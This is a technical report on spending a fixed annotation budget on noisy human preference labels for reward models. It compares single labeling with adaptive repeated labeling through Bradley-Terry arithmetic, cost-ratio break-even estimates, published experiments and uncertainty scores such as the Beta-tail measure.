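# Adaptive repeated labeling under a fixed annotation budget

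## Noisy preference labels, repeated votes and the budget

Adaptive repeated labeling is a way to spend a fixed annotation budget when labelers make mistakes. An adaptive buyer pays for extra labels only on the items where they are likely to matter. The usual alternatives are to buy one label per item (single labeling) or the same number of labels for every item. The method comes from crowdsourced classification. Marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it cheap to ask several strangers whether two web pages described the same product, and Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, worked out when another label on an old item is worth more than a first label on a new one.

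Developers of language models now face that choice with a different kind of item. They show an annotator a prompt with two responses and ask which response is better. A comparison is the prompt with its two responses, a label is one annotator's answer, and a repeat label is any answer after the first on the same comparison.

### How comparisons train a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the labels first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. An annotator supplies no scores, only "A is better", so the training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

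P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the probability depends only on the gap between them. At a gap of 0 the probability is 0.50, at 1 it is 0.73, at 2 it is 0.88 and at 3 it is 0.95. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The annotator's impression of each response is its score plus random noise, and the annotator picks the response with the higher impression. Noise reverses the order of two responses more often when they are close in quality, which is why annotators agree less on close pairs.

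Training looks for scores that minimize this loss, summed over all labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A two points above B. A label for A adds 0.13 to the loss, and a label for B adds 2.13. The gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.12 for the A label and 0.88 for the B label, so one label for B offsets about seven for A. If 88% of annotators prefer A, the gradients balance and the gap stays at two points. Some disagreement among labels is therefore useful, because the model can learn that two responses are close only from such disagreement. Labels do harm when they vary more than the preferences behind them or favor the wrong response. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still used this loss alone to train eight reward models on 26 million comparisons, and its 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open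 reward model on seven benchmarks.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment that tests the point about close pairs directly. Ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% in the 46 comparisons where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% in the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Bradley-Terry also predicts less agreement on closer pairs, but with so few comparisons, chance alone could produce a difference of this size.

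### Four causes of a surprising label

Suppose four annotators prefer A and a fifth prefers B. The fifth label can have four different causes, and buying more labels helps with some more than others.

The annotator may have misread the prompt or guessed on a close pair. The people who changed their choices after three days were contradicting their own earlier judgments, so random error probably accounts for much of their inconsistency. These errors have no common direction, so other people's votes cancel them out.

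Annotators may also disagree because they want different things from a response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per comparison. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted these disagreements by cause, with some assigned more than one. Differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, underspecified prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to only 14% and 24%. In one case, the user asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. The three researchers who sorted the cases agreed only moderately with each other, but this is unlikely to overturn the broad finding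 that many disagreements came from differences in what annotators wanted.

More votes can't correct a label that expresses a taste, because the label isn't wrong. Repeated labels can instead measure how annotators split. The more common practice of training on the majority's choice discards that measurement, while Fang and colleagues keep it by training on the fraction of annotators who chose response A. Training on every individual label may not be enough to make a reward model reflect the split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models trained this way favored one response about as firmly when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

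Annotators can also make the same mistakes. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe length bias, a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, and sycophancy bias, a preference for responses that flatter or agree with the user. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the judgment too much. When most annotators share such a bias, more votes reinforce the mistake, and the one surprising label may be correct.

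Finally, an annotator may flip labels on purpose. A lone saboteur among honest annotators is outvoted on most items and looks much like a careless worker. A coordinated group has the same effect as a shared bias, though the bias is deliberate.

### What a majority vote buys

Voting works best under three assumptions: each item has one right answer, every annotator gives it with the same probability p (the annotator accuracy), and annotators err independently. Take 2N+1 labels, an odd number so that no ties arise. The aggregated label, meaning the single answer inferred from all the votes, is right whenever at most N of the labels are wrong. The probability of exactly i wrong labels is the number of ways to pick which i are wrong, times the probability of each such pattern. Adding these up from i = 0 to i = N gives the formula in Ipeirotis and colleagues:

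q = Σ (i = 0 to N) C(2N+1, i) · p^(2N+1−i) · (1−p)^i

If three independent labels are each correct with probability p, their majority vote is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p). At p = 0.7, the two terms are 0.343 and 0.441, so the majority is correct with probability 0.784.

| Annotator accuracy p | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
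| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 |

The gain in accuracy from going from one label to three simplifies to p(1−p)(2p−1). It is zero for annotators who guess at random and for perfect annotators, and it peaks near p = 0.79, at just under ten percentage points. Below p = 0.5 the gain is negative, and every extra pair of votes makes the aggregated label less accurate. This can happen on a particular comparison even when annotators are accurate on average, if most of them are misled in the same way.

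When annotators differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. If three people have accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their majority is right 78.8% of the time. Ipeirotis and colleagues also assume that p does not depend on the item. This is a simplification for classification, but for preference data it contradicts the Bradley-Terry model, under which accuracy falls towards 0.5 as two responses get closer in quality. Three votes on a close comparison therefore improve accuracy much less than the average p would suggest.

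Preference labels have no answer key, so nobody can observe p directly, but datasets report how often two annotators agree. Under the voting assumptions, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate is therefore a = p² + (1−p)², so p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two authors labeled the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries, which would put p at 0.89 and 0.72. The paper also cites the 63% agreement that Anthropic's researchers reported in 2022 for their helpfulness data, equivalent to p = 0.75. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. The 68.0% of people who repeated their own choice after three days gives p = 0.80 by the same arithmetic. These conversions are rough, because a shared bias raises agreement without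 raising accuracy, and differences of taste lower agreement even when nobody has made a mistake. Still, 0.7 to 0.9 looks like a sensible working range for p, and the first two repeats help most in that range.

Some published figures look far better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, where kappa is agreement corrected for chance and 1 is perfect. But that figure was computed after keeping only the three labels on each comparison that agreed most and dropping comparisons where even those three differed widely. On unfiltered labels, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. A buyer planning how many labels to order needs the unfiltered figure, because it reflects the quality of each new label as it arrives.

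### The budget, and why equal numbers waste it

Every item costs something before anyone labels it. Somebody has to photograph the storefront, or write the prompt and generate the responses. Write C_U for the cost of one unlabeled item and C_L for the cost of one label, as Ipeirotis and colleagues do. A budget B that pays for n items and m labels in total is then

B = C_U · n + C_L · m

Dividing by C_L expresses the budget in labels: B / C_L = ρn + m, where ρ = C_U / C_L is the cost ratio. Suppose the budget would cover 12,000 labels. If new comparisons are free (ρ = 0), the buyer can have 12,000 comparisons with one label each or 4,000 with three. If a new comparison costs as much as three labels (ρ = 3), the buyer can have 3,000 with one label each or 2,000 with three. Tripling the labels per comparison therefore reduces the number of comparisons by two thirds when ρ = 0 and by one third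 when ρ = 3.

Recent figures for one human comparison label range from about $0.50 to $1.50. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour for a session of about half an hour, or about 47 cents a comparison for a participant who judged all 15 pairs. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing the crowdworker bill for a 2022 collection, at least $60,000, by the number of samples. Both figures cover only annotator pay. Buying through a data vendor is a larger commitment, and Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

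New comparisons can be much cheaper than that. In the synthetic pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model generated both the conversations and the responses, and each comparison cost one or two cents in total, including a second model's judgment of the pair. At that cost, ρ is below 0.02 if a human label costs $1.30, and could reach 0.04 if a label costs 47 cents. Prompts written by specialists, or long responses from an expensive model, would raise ρ.

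Builders of large datasets often spread repeat labels evenly across items. Wang and colleagues asked for three to five annotators on every sample, so the 40,476 samples they released took at least 121,000 labels. But once two labels match, a third cannot change the majority. A buyer who pays for a third label only when the first two differ therefore gets exactly the same accuracy as one who buys three labels for every item. At p = 0.7, the first two labels agree 58% of the time, so the average item needs 2.42 labels, a saving of 19%. At p = 0.9, it needs 2.18.

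Disagreement is also partly predictable before anyone labels an item. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four annotators judged 100 pairs of grammar corrections that three language models had already judged. The annotators reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where the models had been unanimous and on 38% of those where the models had split. Some wrong labels may barely change the trained model, while others may distort its scores for a whole class of prompts. After each label, an adaptive method therefore has to decide whether to label a new item or relabel an old one, and which old one, based on what the labels so far suggest about how uncertain each item's label is and how much an error would matter.

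Label noise is harder to handle when comparisons are chosen for how informative they are. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative comparisons to query, because it is still uncertain which item scores higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labels on near-ties are also the most likely to be wrong. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) points out that when an algorithm selects the data, a wrong label distorts both the model and the choice of what to ask next. How much this matters in practice seems to vary. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated ordinary classification on three tabular datasets. On one dataset, errors concentrated on hard items reduced the advantage of choosing uncertain items more than evenly spread errors did, but Uy found no such effect on the other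 two.

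## Choosing between a repeat label and a new comparison

Before choosing which comparisons to relabel, a buyer has to decide how much of the budget to spend on repeat labels. Developers have no standard answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes current pipelines as differing widely in how they choose annotators and combine their answers. Most of the controlled evidence comes from classification, where researchers can take a dataset with known answers, corrupt the labels at a chosen rate, and measure how well the trained classifier predicts the correct answers.

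### Experiments with simulated annotators

Ipeirotis and colleagues did this with eight datasets of 958 to 8,124 items. They held out 30% of each dataset for testing and acquired simulated labels for the rest, each correct with probability p. They trained a decision tree, which classifies an item by applying a series of tests to its features, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

Their simplest policy, fixed round-robin, repeatedly labels a fixed set of items in turn. On a dataset of mushrooms, with p = 0.6 and a set of 100 items, this worked better than using the same number of labels on new items. With p = 0.8 and a set of 50, labeling new items once each worked better. The repeats eventually corrected all 50 labels, but 50 mushrooms were too few to learn the task from. Labeling new items is the better choice while each one still raises the model's accuracy steeply.

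Generalized round-robin also buys new items and gives each one k labels. Each item then costs as much as ρ + k labels, compared with ρ + 1 under single labeling. Ipeirotis and colleagues tried three settings on the mushroom data at p = 0.6: k = 10 with free items (ρ = 0), k = 5 with ρ = 3, and k = 12 with ρ = 10. Repeated labeling did better than single labeling in all three, and its advantage generally grew with ρ. At ρ = 3, five labels per item with a majority vote beat single labeling on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other.

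Repeated labeling's win at ρ = 0 is surprising, since collecting ten labels per item means labeling only a tenth as many items. The comparison at larger budgets is skewed toward repeated labeling, because single labeling ran out of the roughly 5,700 mushrooms available for training. But repeated labeling was already ahead at budgets that both policies could spend in full.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found much less favorable results for repeat labels. They used twelve datasets, treated new items as free, and set each budget at half the number of items in the dataset. Their classifier was logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single flat boundary. They stopped buying labels for an item once its majority was settled, which cost less than buying a fixed number per item. Even so, at p = 0.55 repeats improved the classifier on only 5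 of the 12 datasets.

### Why the same repeats help one learner and hurt another

Lin and colleagues explain the split by the flexibility of the learner, the accuracy of the annotators and the size of the budget.

They illustrate the effect of a learner's flexibility with the task of deciding from age alone whether someone is a senior citizen, where the true rule is "older than 65". A learner that can place only one cutoff will put it near 65 even if many labels are wrong, because it can't fit the individual errors. Labeling additional people helps it, especially people close to 65. A learner that can divide the ages into any number of ranges will create a separate range for each wrong label, so it needs cleaner data. Repeats helped on exactly the five datasets with at least 100 features, and each added feature gives logistic regression more freedom to fit errors. In a simulation with 50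 features, 500 labels and p = 0.75, logistic regression did best with single labeling, while decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers did better with repeats. This probably explains much of the disagreement with Ipeirotis and colleagues, who used trees.

A learner that does better with repeat labels may still be the wrong choice. On the twelve datasets, Lin and colleagues found that decision trees nearly always gained from repeats but were still less accurate than logistic regression.

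Repeat labels help most when annotators are moderately accurate. If annotators are very poor, their labels are nearly random and majority votes barely improve them. In simulations with decision trees and 500 labels, buying up to three labels per item helped most when annotator accuracy p was between 0.65 and 0.75, and buying up to five or seven helped most at 0.65; with excellent annotators, single labeling always worked better.

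Single labeling catches up with repeated labeling as the budget grows. Decision trees trained on repeats were ahead until the budget reached about 60,000 labels with p = 0.75, and about 4,000 with p = 0.55. A small training set contains too few items for the labeling errors to cancel out, so the learner fits the errors. In a large one, each item has many similar neighbors, most of them correctly labeled, and the learner in effect takes a vote among them. A repeat label then duplicates the effect of this vote, while a new item also gives the learner a case it has not seen. Ipeirotis and colleagues may have seen the lead of repeats grow with spending because their experiments stopped at a few thousand items.

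### A break-even cost ratio

Neither paper gives a value of ρ at which repeats become worthwhile, so the estimate below is this report's own approximation. It assumes that the information in a training item is proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is the accuracy of its label. A coin-flip label (q = 0.5) then provides no information, and a perfect label provides one unit. A bound used by Lin and colleagues gives this form some theoretical support. In that bound, the number of items needed to reach a given error grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2 · noise)², and 1 − 2 · noise equals 2q − 1 when noise is 1 − q.

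Under single labeling, an item costs ρ + 1 and carries (2p − 1)². With three labels it costs ρ + 3 and carries (2q − 1)², where q is now the accuracy of the majority vote. Triple labeling gives more information for the money when

(2q − 1)² / (ρ + 3) > (2p − 1)² / (ρ + 1)

Write R for the ratio (2q − 1)² / (2p − 1)², the factor by which two extra labels multiply an item's information. The condition becomes

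ρ > (3 − R) / (R − 1)

At p = 0.7, the majority of three labels is right with probability 0.784, so R = (0.568 / 0.4)² = 2.016 and the threshold is 0.984 / 1.016 = 0.97. The last column below is for a buyer who pays for a third label only when the first two differ, which takes 2 + 2p(1 − p) labels on average.

| Annotator accuracy p | Information multiplied by (R) | Break-even ρ, always three labels | Break-even ρ, third label only after a disagreement |
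|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.19 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.02 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

R is never more than 2.25, so if new items are free, labeling three items once each always gives more information than labeling one item three times. New items are usually almost free compared with human labels. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for a human preference label and reports a cost of $0.0023 for each training example produced by GPT-4o. If two responses cost twice that and the prompt is free, ρ is about 0.007, far below every threshold in the table. Repeat labels become attractive only when prompts or responses are expensive to produce.

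AI labels reverse the cost ratio. *Balancing the Budget* prices a GPT-4o preference label at $0.0011, which makes ρ about 4, high enough for repeat labels to be worthwhile at any p up to almost 0.9. This assumes independent errors, but a model asked the same question several times tends to repeat the same mistake.

The approximation agrees with two of the three mushroom experiments. At p = 0.6 and ρ = 3, five labels per item give 3.3 times the information of one label for twice the cost. At ρ = 10, twelve labels give about 6.4 times the information, also for twice the cost. At ρ = 0, ten labels give about 5.4 times the information for ten times the cost, so the approximation predicts an easy win for single labeling, but single labeling lost in the experiment. The formula has no term for a learner that memorizes wrong labels, so it underestimates the benefit of repeat labels for flexible learners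 on small budgets.

Its other assumptions can fail in either direction:

- It treats every item as equally hard, so it overvalues uniform repeats on preference data, where errors concentrate on close comparisons.
- It treats all annotators as equally accurate. If they differ, overlapping labels also reveal who is unreliable, and Lin and colleagues expect repeats to be worth more.
- It throws away the vote count. If training gives a 3–0 item more weight than a 2–1 item, the same arithmetic lowers the first threshold from 0.68 to about 0.12 at p = 0.6, but only from 4.1 to 3.9 at p = 0.9. Ipeirotis and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Keeping the split among the votes beat majority voting on all eight datasets at p = 0.6, and made no difference at p = 0.8.
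- It assumes a supply of new items as useful as the old ones. When the supply runs out, repeats are the only thing left to buy.

The formula also applies only when a correct answer exists. *Learning to vary* (2025) covers a task that has none, training a language model to reproduce the spread of words that different people would write next. In its GPT-2 experiments, which tried 1, 2, 4, 16 and 32 labels per prompt, about 16 worked as well as all of the roughly 40 available. This shows that modeling disagreement may require far more repeats than finding the majority's answer. However, the experiments did not hold the total number of labels fixed, so they do not show that 16 labels on one prompt are better than one label on each of 16 prompts.

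### Labels from real annotators

Simulated errors fall on items at random, but real annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous items. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used language datasets with several human labels per item. They fixed the budget at 12,000 labels and compared training on 12,000 items labeled once with training on 4,000 items labeled three times, using the majority label. They also trained on 12,000 items with the datasets' best available labels to get an upper bound. The table gives scores averaged over the models they tested, the largest of which had 750 million parameters.

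| Task | 4,000 items, three labels | 12,000 items, one label | 12,000 items, best labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 80.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Natural language inference | 56.9 | 58.7 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 59.8 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Question answering | 26.9 | 28.6 | 30.1 |

Single labeling performed better in all eleven combinations of task and model. Some of the gaps are small relative to the variation between training runs, particularly in question answering, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. The limited effect of label errors helps explain it. Replacing each single label with the best available one would have added only 0.5 to 1.5 points (right-hand column), so correcting some of the errors did not justify giving up two thirds of the items.

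These results also suggest that parameter count is a poor measure of flexibility as Lin and colleagues use the term. A network with 750 million parameters can memorize 12,000 labels, yet it did not need repeat labels. It had already learned a lot about language before it saw any labels, which probably steers it away from odd rules that would fit the errors.

Chen and colleagues found that a small share of repeat labels helped when they chose the items well. They labeled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items that the model fitted worst. This beat single labeling by 0.1 to 0.7 points on average. In a test with one of the models, choosing the 1,000 items at random scored below single labeling on all four tasks, so a buyer with no good way to select items should expect little from repeats. They also varied the split on the sentiment task, and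 the best result came from spending two thirds of the budget on first labels, which meant labeling 8,000 items once and relabeling 2,000 of them.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, looked at another benefit of repeats, which is that they expose bad annotators. The usual method, expectation-maximization (EM), estimates each person's accuracy from how often they agree with others on the same items. With one label per item nobody ever disagrees, and EM concludes that everyone is perfect. Khetan and colleagues let the classifier take the place of the other annotators:

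1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Treat its predictions as provisional answers, and count how often each annotator agrees with them.
3. Retrain the classifier, weighting each possible answer by how probable it is given the labels and the records of the people who gave them.

A classifier can help identify unreliable annotators even when each item has only one label, as long as each annotator labels enough items. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with simulated annotators. One in five was always right and the rest guessed, so about 28% of the labels were correct. At a fixed budget, the classifier-based method did best with one label per image, while a version of standard EM kept improving up to five. Repeat labels helped EM largely by showing which annotators were guessing, and the classifier could provide that evidence without them. One label per image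 also worked best on ImageNet with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO with 35,000 real crowd labels, which covered between 5,000 and 35,000 images depending on how many labels each image received.

Khetan and colleagues also prove a bound on the classifier's error for two classes. At a fixed total number of labels, it is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per item and β measures how much doubt remains about the true answer after r labels. Repeats raise the numerator but reduce β. With one label, β = 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.825 the expression comes to 2.37 for one label and 2.38 for two or three, so the options are nearly tied, and above that accuracy one label is best. Below it the bound favors repeats even when new items are free, which contradicts the break-even formula. But the bound describes a worst case, and in the experiments one label stayed best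 at much lower accuracies.

Step 3 gives less weight to annotators who often disagree with the reward model. This is a risk for preference data, because such an annotator may be careless or may want something different from most people. A few repeat labels from other annotators would not distinguish the two cases, but asking the same annotator to judge some comparisons again might.

### Do the results carry over to reward models?

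No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of human labels per comparison while holding total cost fixed. Researchers could run one with MultiPref, which has four labels for each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) draws one of the four at random for training, to imitate how developers usually collect preferences. Researchers could rerun that training with half as many comparisons and two labels each, or a quarter as many with all four.

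*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a search study, is the closest recent experiment with a fixed number of labels. It compares labeling one relevant passage for every query with labeling two, three or four for proportionally fewer queries. Ranking quality at the top of the results fell as the number of passages per query rose. The extra labels for each query went to different passages, not to repeat judgments of the same one, and a language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment supports spreading labels widely more than it tests whether repeat labels correct errors. For preference pairs, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) likewise reports that under tight budgets, a method that chose more diverse, less redundant pairs produced better data than random pairing.

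A reward model has a further reason to prefer breadth, because it can pool information across comparisons. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work this out for a simplified case. Take one prompt with K responses, and collect n labels on every possible pair. One way to estimate how often people prefer response i to response j is to use only the n labels on that pair. A reward model instead gives each response a single score, and every comparison that includes response i helps to estimate it. If the preferences really do come from such scores, these are the bounds on the largest error, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ:

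- Each pair separately: √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )
- Pooled through scores: √( 2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

For large K, the pooled bound is smaller by a factor of order √K. With ten responses and δ = 0.05, it is smaller by a factor of 1.9. Separate estimation would need about three and a half times as many labels per pair to get the same improvement. So if the label on A against B looks doubtful, comparing A with C and B with C is another way to improve the estimate of how A compares with B, and it also provides information about C.

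Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, in which case the calculation shows no gain from pooling. A reward model can still pool across prompts, for example by learning that people dislike invented citations wherever they appear, but Formenti and colleagues do not analyze this. Pooling also does not correct errors that all annotators share, such as a bias towards longer responses.

Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the most direct evidence that more comparisons can fail to improve a reward model. Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated public comparisons to their seed data, and the resulting model did not beat one trained on the seed data alone. When they added only comparisons whose labels passed a check, scores continued to rise as the data grew. Scores rose further when they flipped the labels that had failed the check and added those comparisons back, which suggests that many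 of the original labels were wrong.

The experiments used different kinds of new labels, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. In *Clean or Annotate*, new items got labels as good as the old ones. The 12 million comparisons came from many public sources, where language models often produced the labels, and such labels probably share biases that more data would not average out. Liu and colleagues also did not match costs, so their result does not show that checking an old label is better than buying a new one of equal quality.

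They also compared ways of checking labels. Their starting model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this by 0.4 points, and those who also saw notes on the task and on what the user probably wanted raised it by 1.1. The full protocol, which included search engines and help from strong language models, raised it by 3.2. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1. Checking an old label is a form of repeat labeling, and here its value depended heavily on whether the second annotator was better equipped than the first. A buyer who can afford some repeats may get more from a few careful ones than from many quick ones.

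A project can also spend money on making each comparison easier to judge. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study comparisons that pair the best of N generated responses with another from the same batch. A larger N gives wider gaps in quality but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, a reward model trained on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 comparisons with N = 2. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap.

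The saving depends on how annotators find the best response. A knockout tournament among sixteen responses takes 15 pairwise comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues write that it takes at most log₂ N, or 4, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 judgments each, the 2,048 sixteen-response comparisons would need 30,720 labels, nearly four times as many as the alternative. A large N therefore saves human effort only if people can pick out the best response at a glance, as they perhaps can with images, or if a model does the first rounds. An existing reward model made every choice in the experiment, so it involved no human error.

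### Running a pilot

Single labeling is a reasonable default for ordinary human comparisons when responses are cheap. A pilot can test this default. For example, a pilot with 3,000 comparisons and 5,000 labels would cost $3,350 at $0.67 per label.

1. **Record costs.** Work out ρ from actual spending, counting prompt writing, generation and screening as part of the cost of a new comparison.
2. **Buy the labels.** Get one label for each of the 3,000 comparisons. Choose 1,000 of them at random and get two more labels for each, from different people.
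3. **Estimate p.** Count how often two annotators agree on the 1,000 comparisons, and convert that rate into p with the earlier formula. If two of the labels agree 68% of the time, sampling error leaves p between about 0.77 and 0.82.
4. **Train three reward models.** Give model A the 1,000 comparisons with one label each, model B the same 1,000 with all three labels, and model C all 3,000 with one label each.
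5. **Compare the gains.** B minus A is what 2,000 labels achieve as repeats. C minus A is what they achieve on new comparisons, and also gives the slope of the learning curve. If new comparisons are not free, shrink C until it costs as much as B. At ρ = 1 it should have 2,000 comparisons.

The test set is the only part of the data where every comparison should get repeat labels. Lin and colleagues point out that a test set needs highly accurate labels. Label errors make the difference between models harder to detect, and in the experiments of Chen and colleagues that difference was under two points. For the same reason, each model needs several training runs with different random seeds.

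Agreement rates don't distinguish carelessness from differences in taste, so the pilot should also include golden questions, comparisons with a known answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents effort as a parameter in the Bradley-Terry model, where lower effort moves all of an annotator's choices closer to coin flips. An annotator who fails easy golden questions is probably not trying, while one who passes them but disagrees with others elsewhere may just have different preferences. Estimating p from easy questions alone will give too high a value, because most real comparisons are harder.

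The pilot is smaller than the final dataset, and single labeling tends to improve relative to repeated labeling as budgets grow. If C beats B in the pilot, it will probably also win at full scale. If B wins, the buyer can repeat the comparison with half the pilot data. If B's lead is smaller in the full pilot than in the half-size one, it may disappear at ten times the budget. Buying the main dataset in many small batches would track performance more closely as the data grows, but each batch requires another training run. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), that approach took five extra runs on average to reach 95% of human-level performance. Predicting the required amount of data in advance took only about one extra run, even when the prediction was too low.

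Once the main purchase is under way, too much of the budget may be going to repeats if third labels rarely change the majority, or if test accuracy jumps whenever a batch of new comparisons arrives. If new comparisons have stopped helping but retraining on a relabeled subset still gives a clear gain, the budget should move towards repeats. If neither helps, annotators may share a bias or be working from poor instructions. In that case, the protocol experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest changing how people label before paying for more labels of either kind.

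## Scoring which labels are uncertain enough to repeat

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggested that repeat labels are worth buying only if the buyer can tell which items need them. In most methods, the buyer scores every item after each round of labeling and relabels those with the highest scores. Some scores use only the labels collected so far, and others also use the predictions of a model trained on those labels.

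### Why mixed votes are a poor guide

An obvious rule is to relabel the items whose votes are most mixed. Entropy measures the mixture. If a share x of an item's votes went to A, the entropy is

−x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

The entropy of an item's yes/no labels is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. Ipeirotis and colleagues tried relabeling the items with the highest entropy, using simulated annotators who were right 60% of the time. This rule picked useful items at first but later fell behind round-robin labeling, which spreads repeats evenly, because most of the labels went to a small set of items.

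At p = 0.6, about 600 of every 1,000 votes on an item are correct. After that many votes the answer is practically certain, but the entropy of the votes is still 0.97, and further votes will not lower it. Entropy can also be too low. Three annotators all give the wrong answer on 6.4% of items (0.4³), and because these items have an entropy of zero, the buyer never buys more votes for them. They account for nearly a fifth of the errors that remain after three votes per item.

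### From votes to a probability of error

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, proposed estimating how likely the majority is to be wrong. Let y be the share of all possible annotators who would choose A on this item, and treat every value of y from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first vote. After a votes for A and b votes for B, the probability density of y is proportional to y^a (1 − y)^b, which is the Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution. If most annotators would get the item right, A is the correct answer exactly when y is above 0.5. The label uncertainty of a majority for A is therefore the part of the distribution that lies below 0.5:

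label uncertainty = ∫₀^0.5 y^a (1 − y)^b dy / ∫₀^1 y^a (1 − y)^b dy

This equals the probability of getting at least a + 1 heads in a + b + 1 tosses of a fair coin. With one vote each way, it is the chance of at least two heads in three tosses, or 0.5. With a two-to-one vote, it is the chance of at least three heads in four tosses, or 5/16 = 0.3125. With a three-to-zero vote, it is the chance of four heads in four tosses, or 1/16 = 0.0625.

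The table compares this score with the version of entropy that Ipeirotis and colleagues tested, which adds one imaginary vote to each side to correct for small samples.

| Votes | Corrected entropy | Beta-tail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 3–2 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 2–1 | 0.97 | 0.3125 |
| 3–0 | 0.72 | 0.0625 |
| 600–400 | 0.97 | about 1 in 10 billion |

Entropy gives a 600–400 vote at least as high a priority for another label as a 2–1 vote, while the Beta-tail score treats the 600–400 vote as needing no more labels. Once the Beta-tail scores of the mixed items fall below 0.0625, the buyer goes back to buying labels for the unanimous items.

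The buyer can compute the score without knowing p, but it can understate the chance that a label is wrong. If p is 0.6 on every item, a 3–0 majority is wrong 23% of the time. The score is safer for ranking items than for estimating how many errors remain.

It also assumes that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes. If only 10% of patients have a disease, three votes for "sick" deserve more suspicion than three votes for "healthy". Ipeirotis and colleagues therefore added a correction. If π is the share of items whose true answer is A, and A has at least as many votes as B, then

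Pr(A is correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) · ((a + b)!)² / ((2a)! (2b)!))

and the score is one minus this probability. With π = 0.1, three votes to none for the rare answer score 0.31, while the same vote for the common answer scores 0.006. The buyer can estimate π by starting at 0.5, computing the probability for every item, taking the average as the new π, and repeating. The derivation uses the votes twice, once to estimate how accurate annotators are on the item and once to weigh the two answers, so this score too is better read as a ranking.

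The correction gave cleaner labels on the two datasets where fewer than 10% of items were positive, and made little difference on the other six. Preference data need the correction only if one position has a built-in advantage, for example because response A always comes from a stronger model. Showing the responses in random order makes π = 0.5.

### Adding a model's predictions

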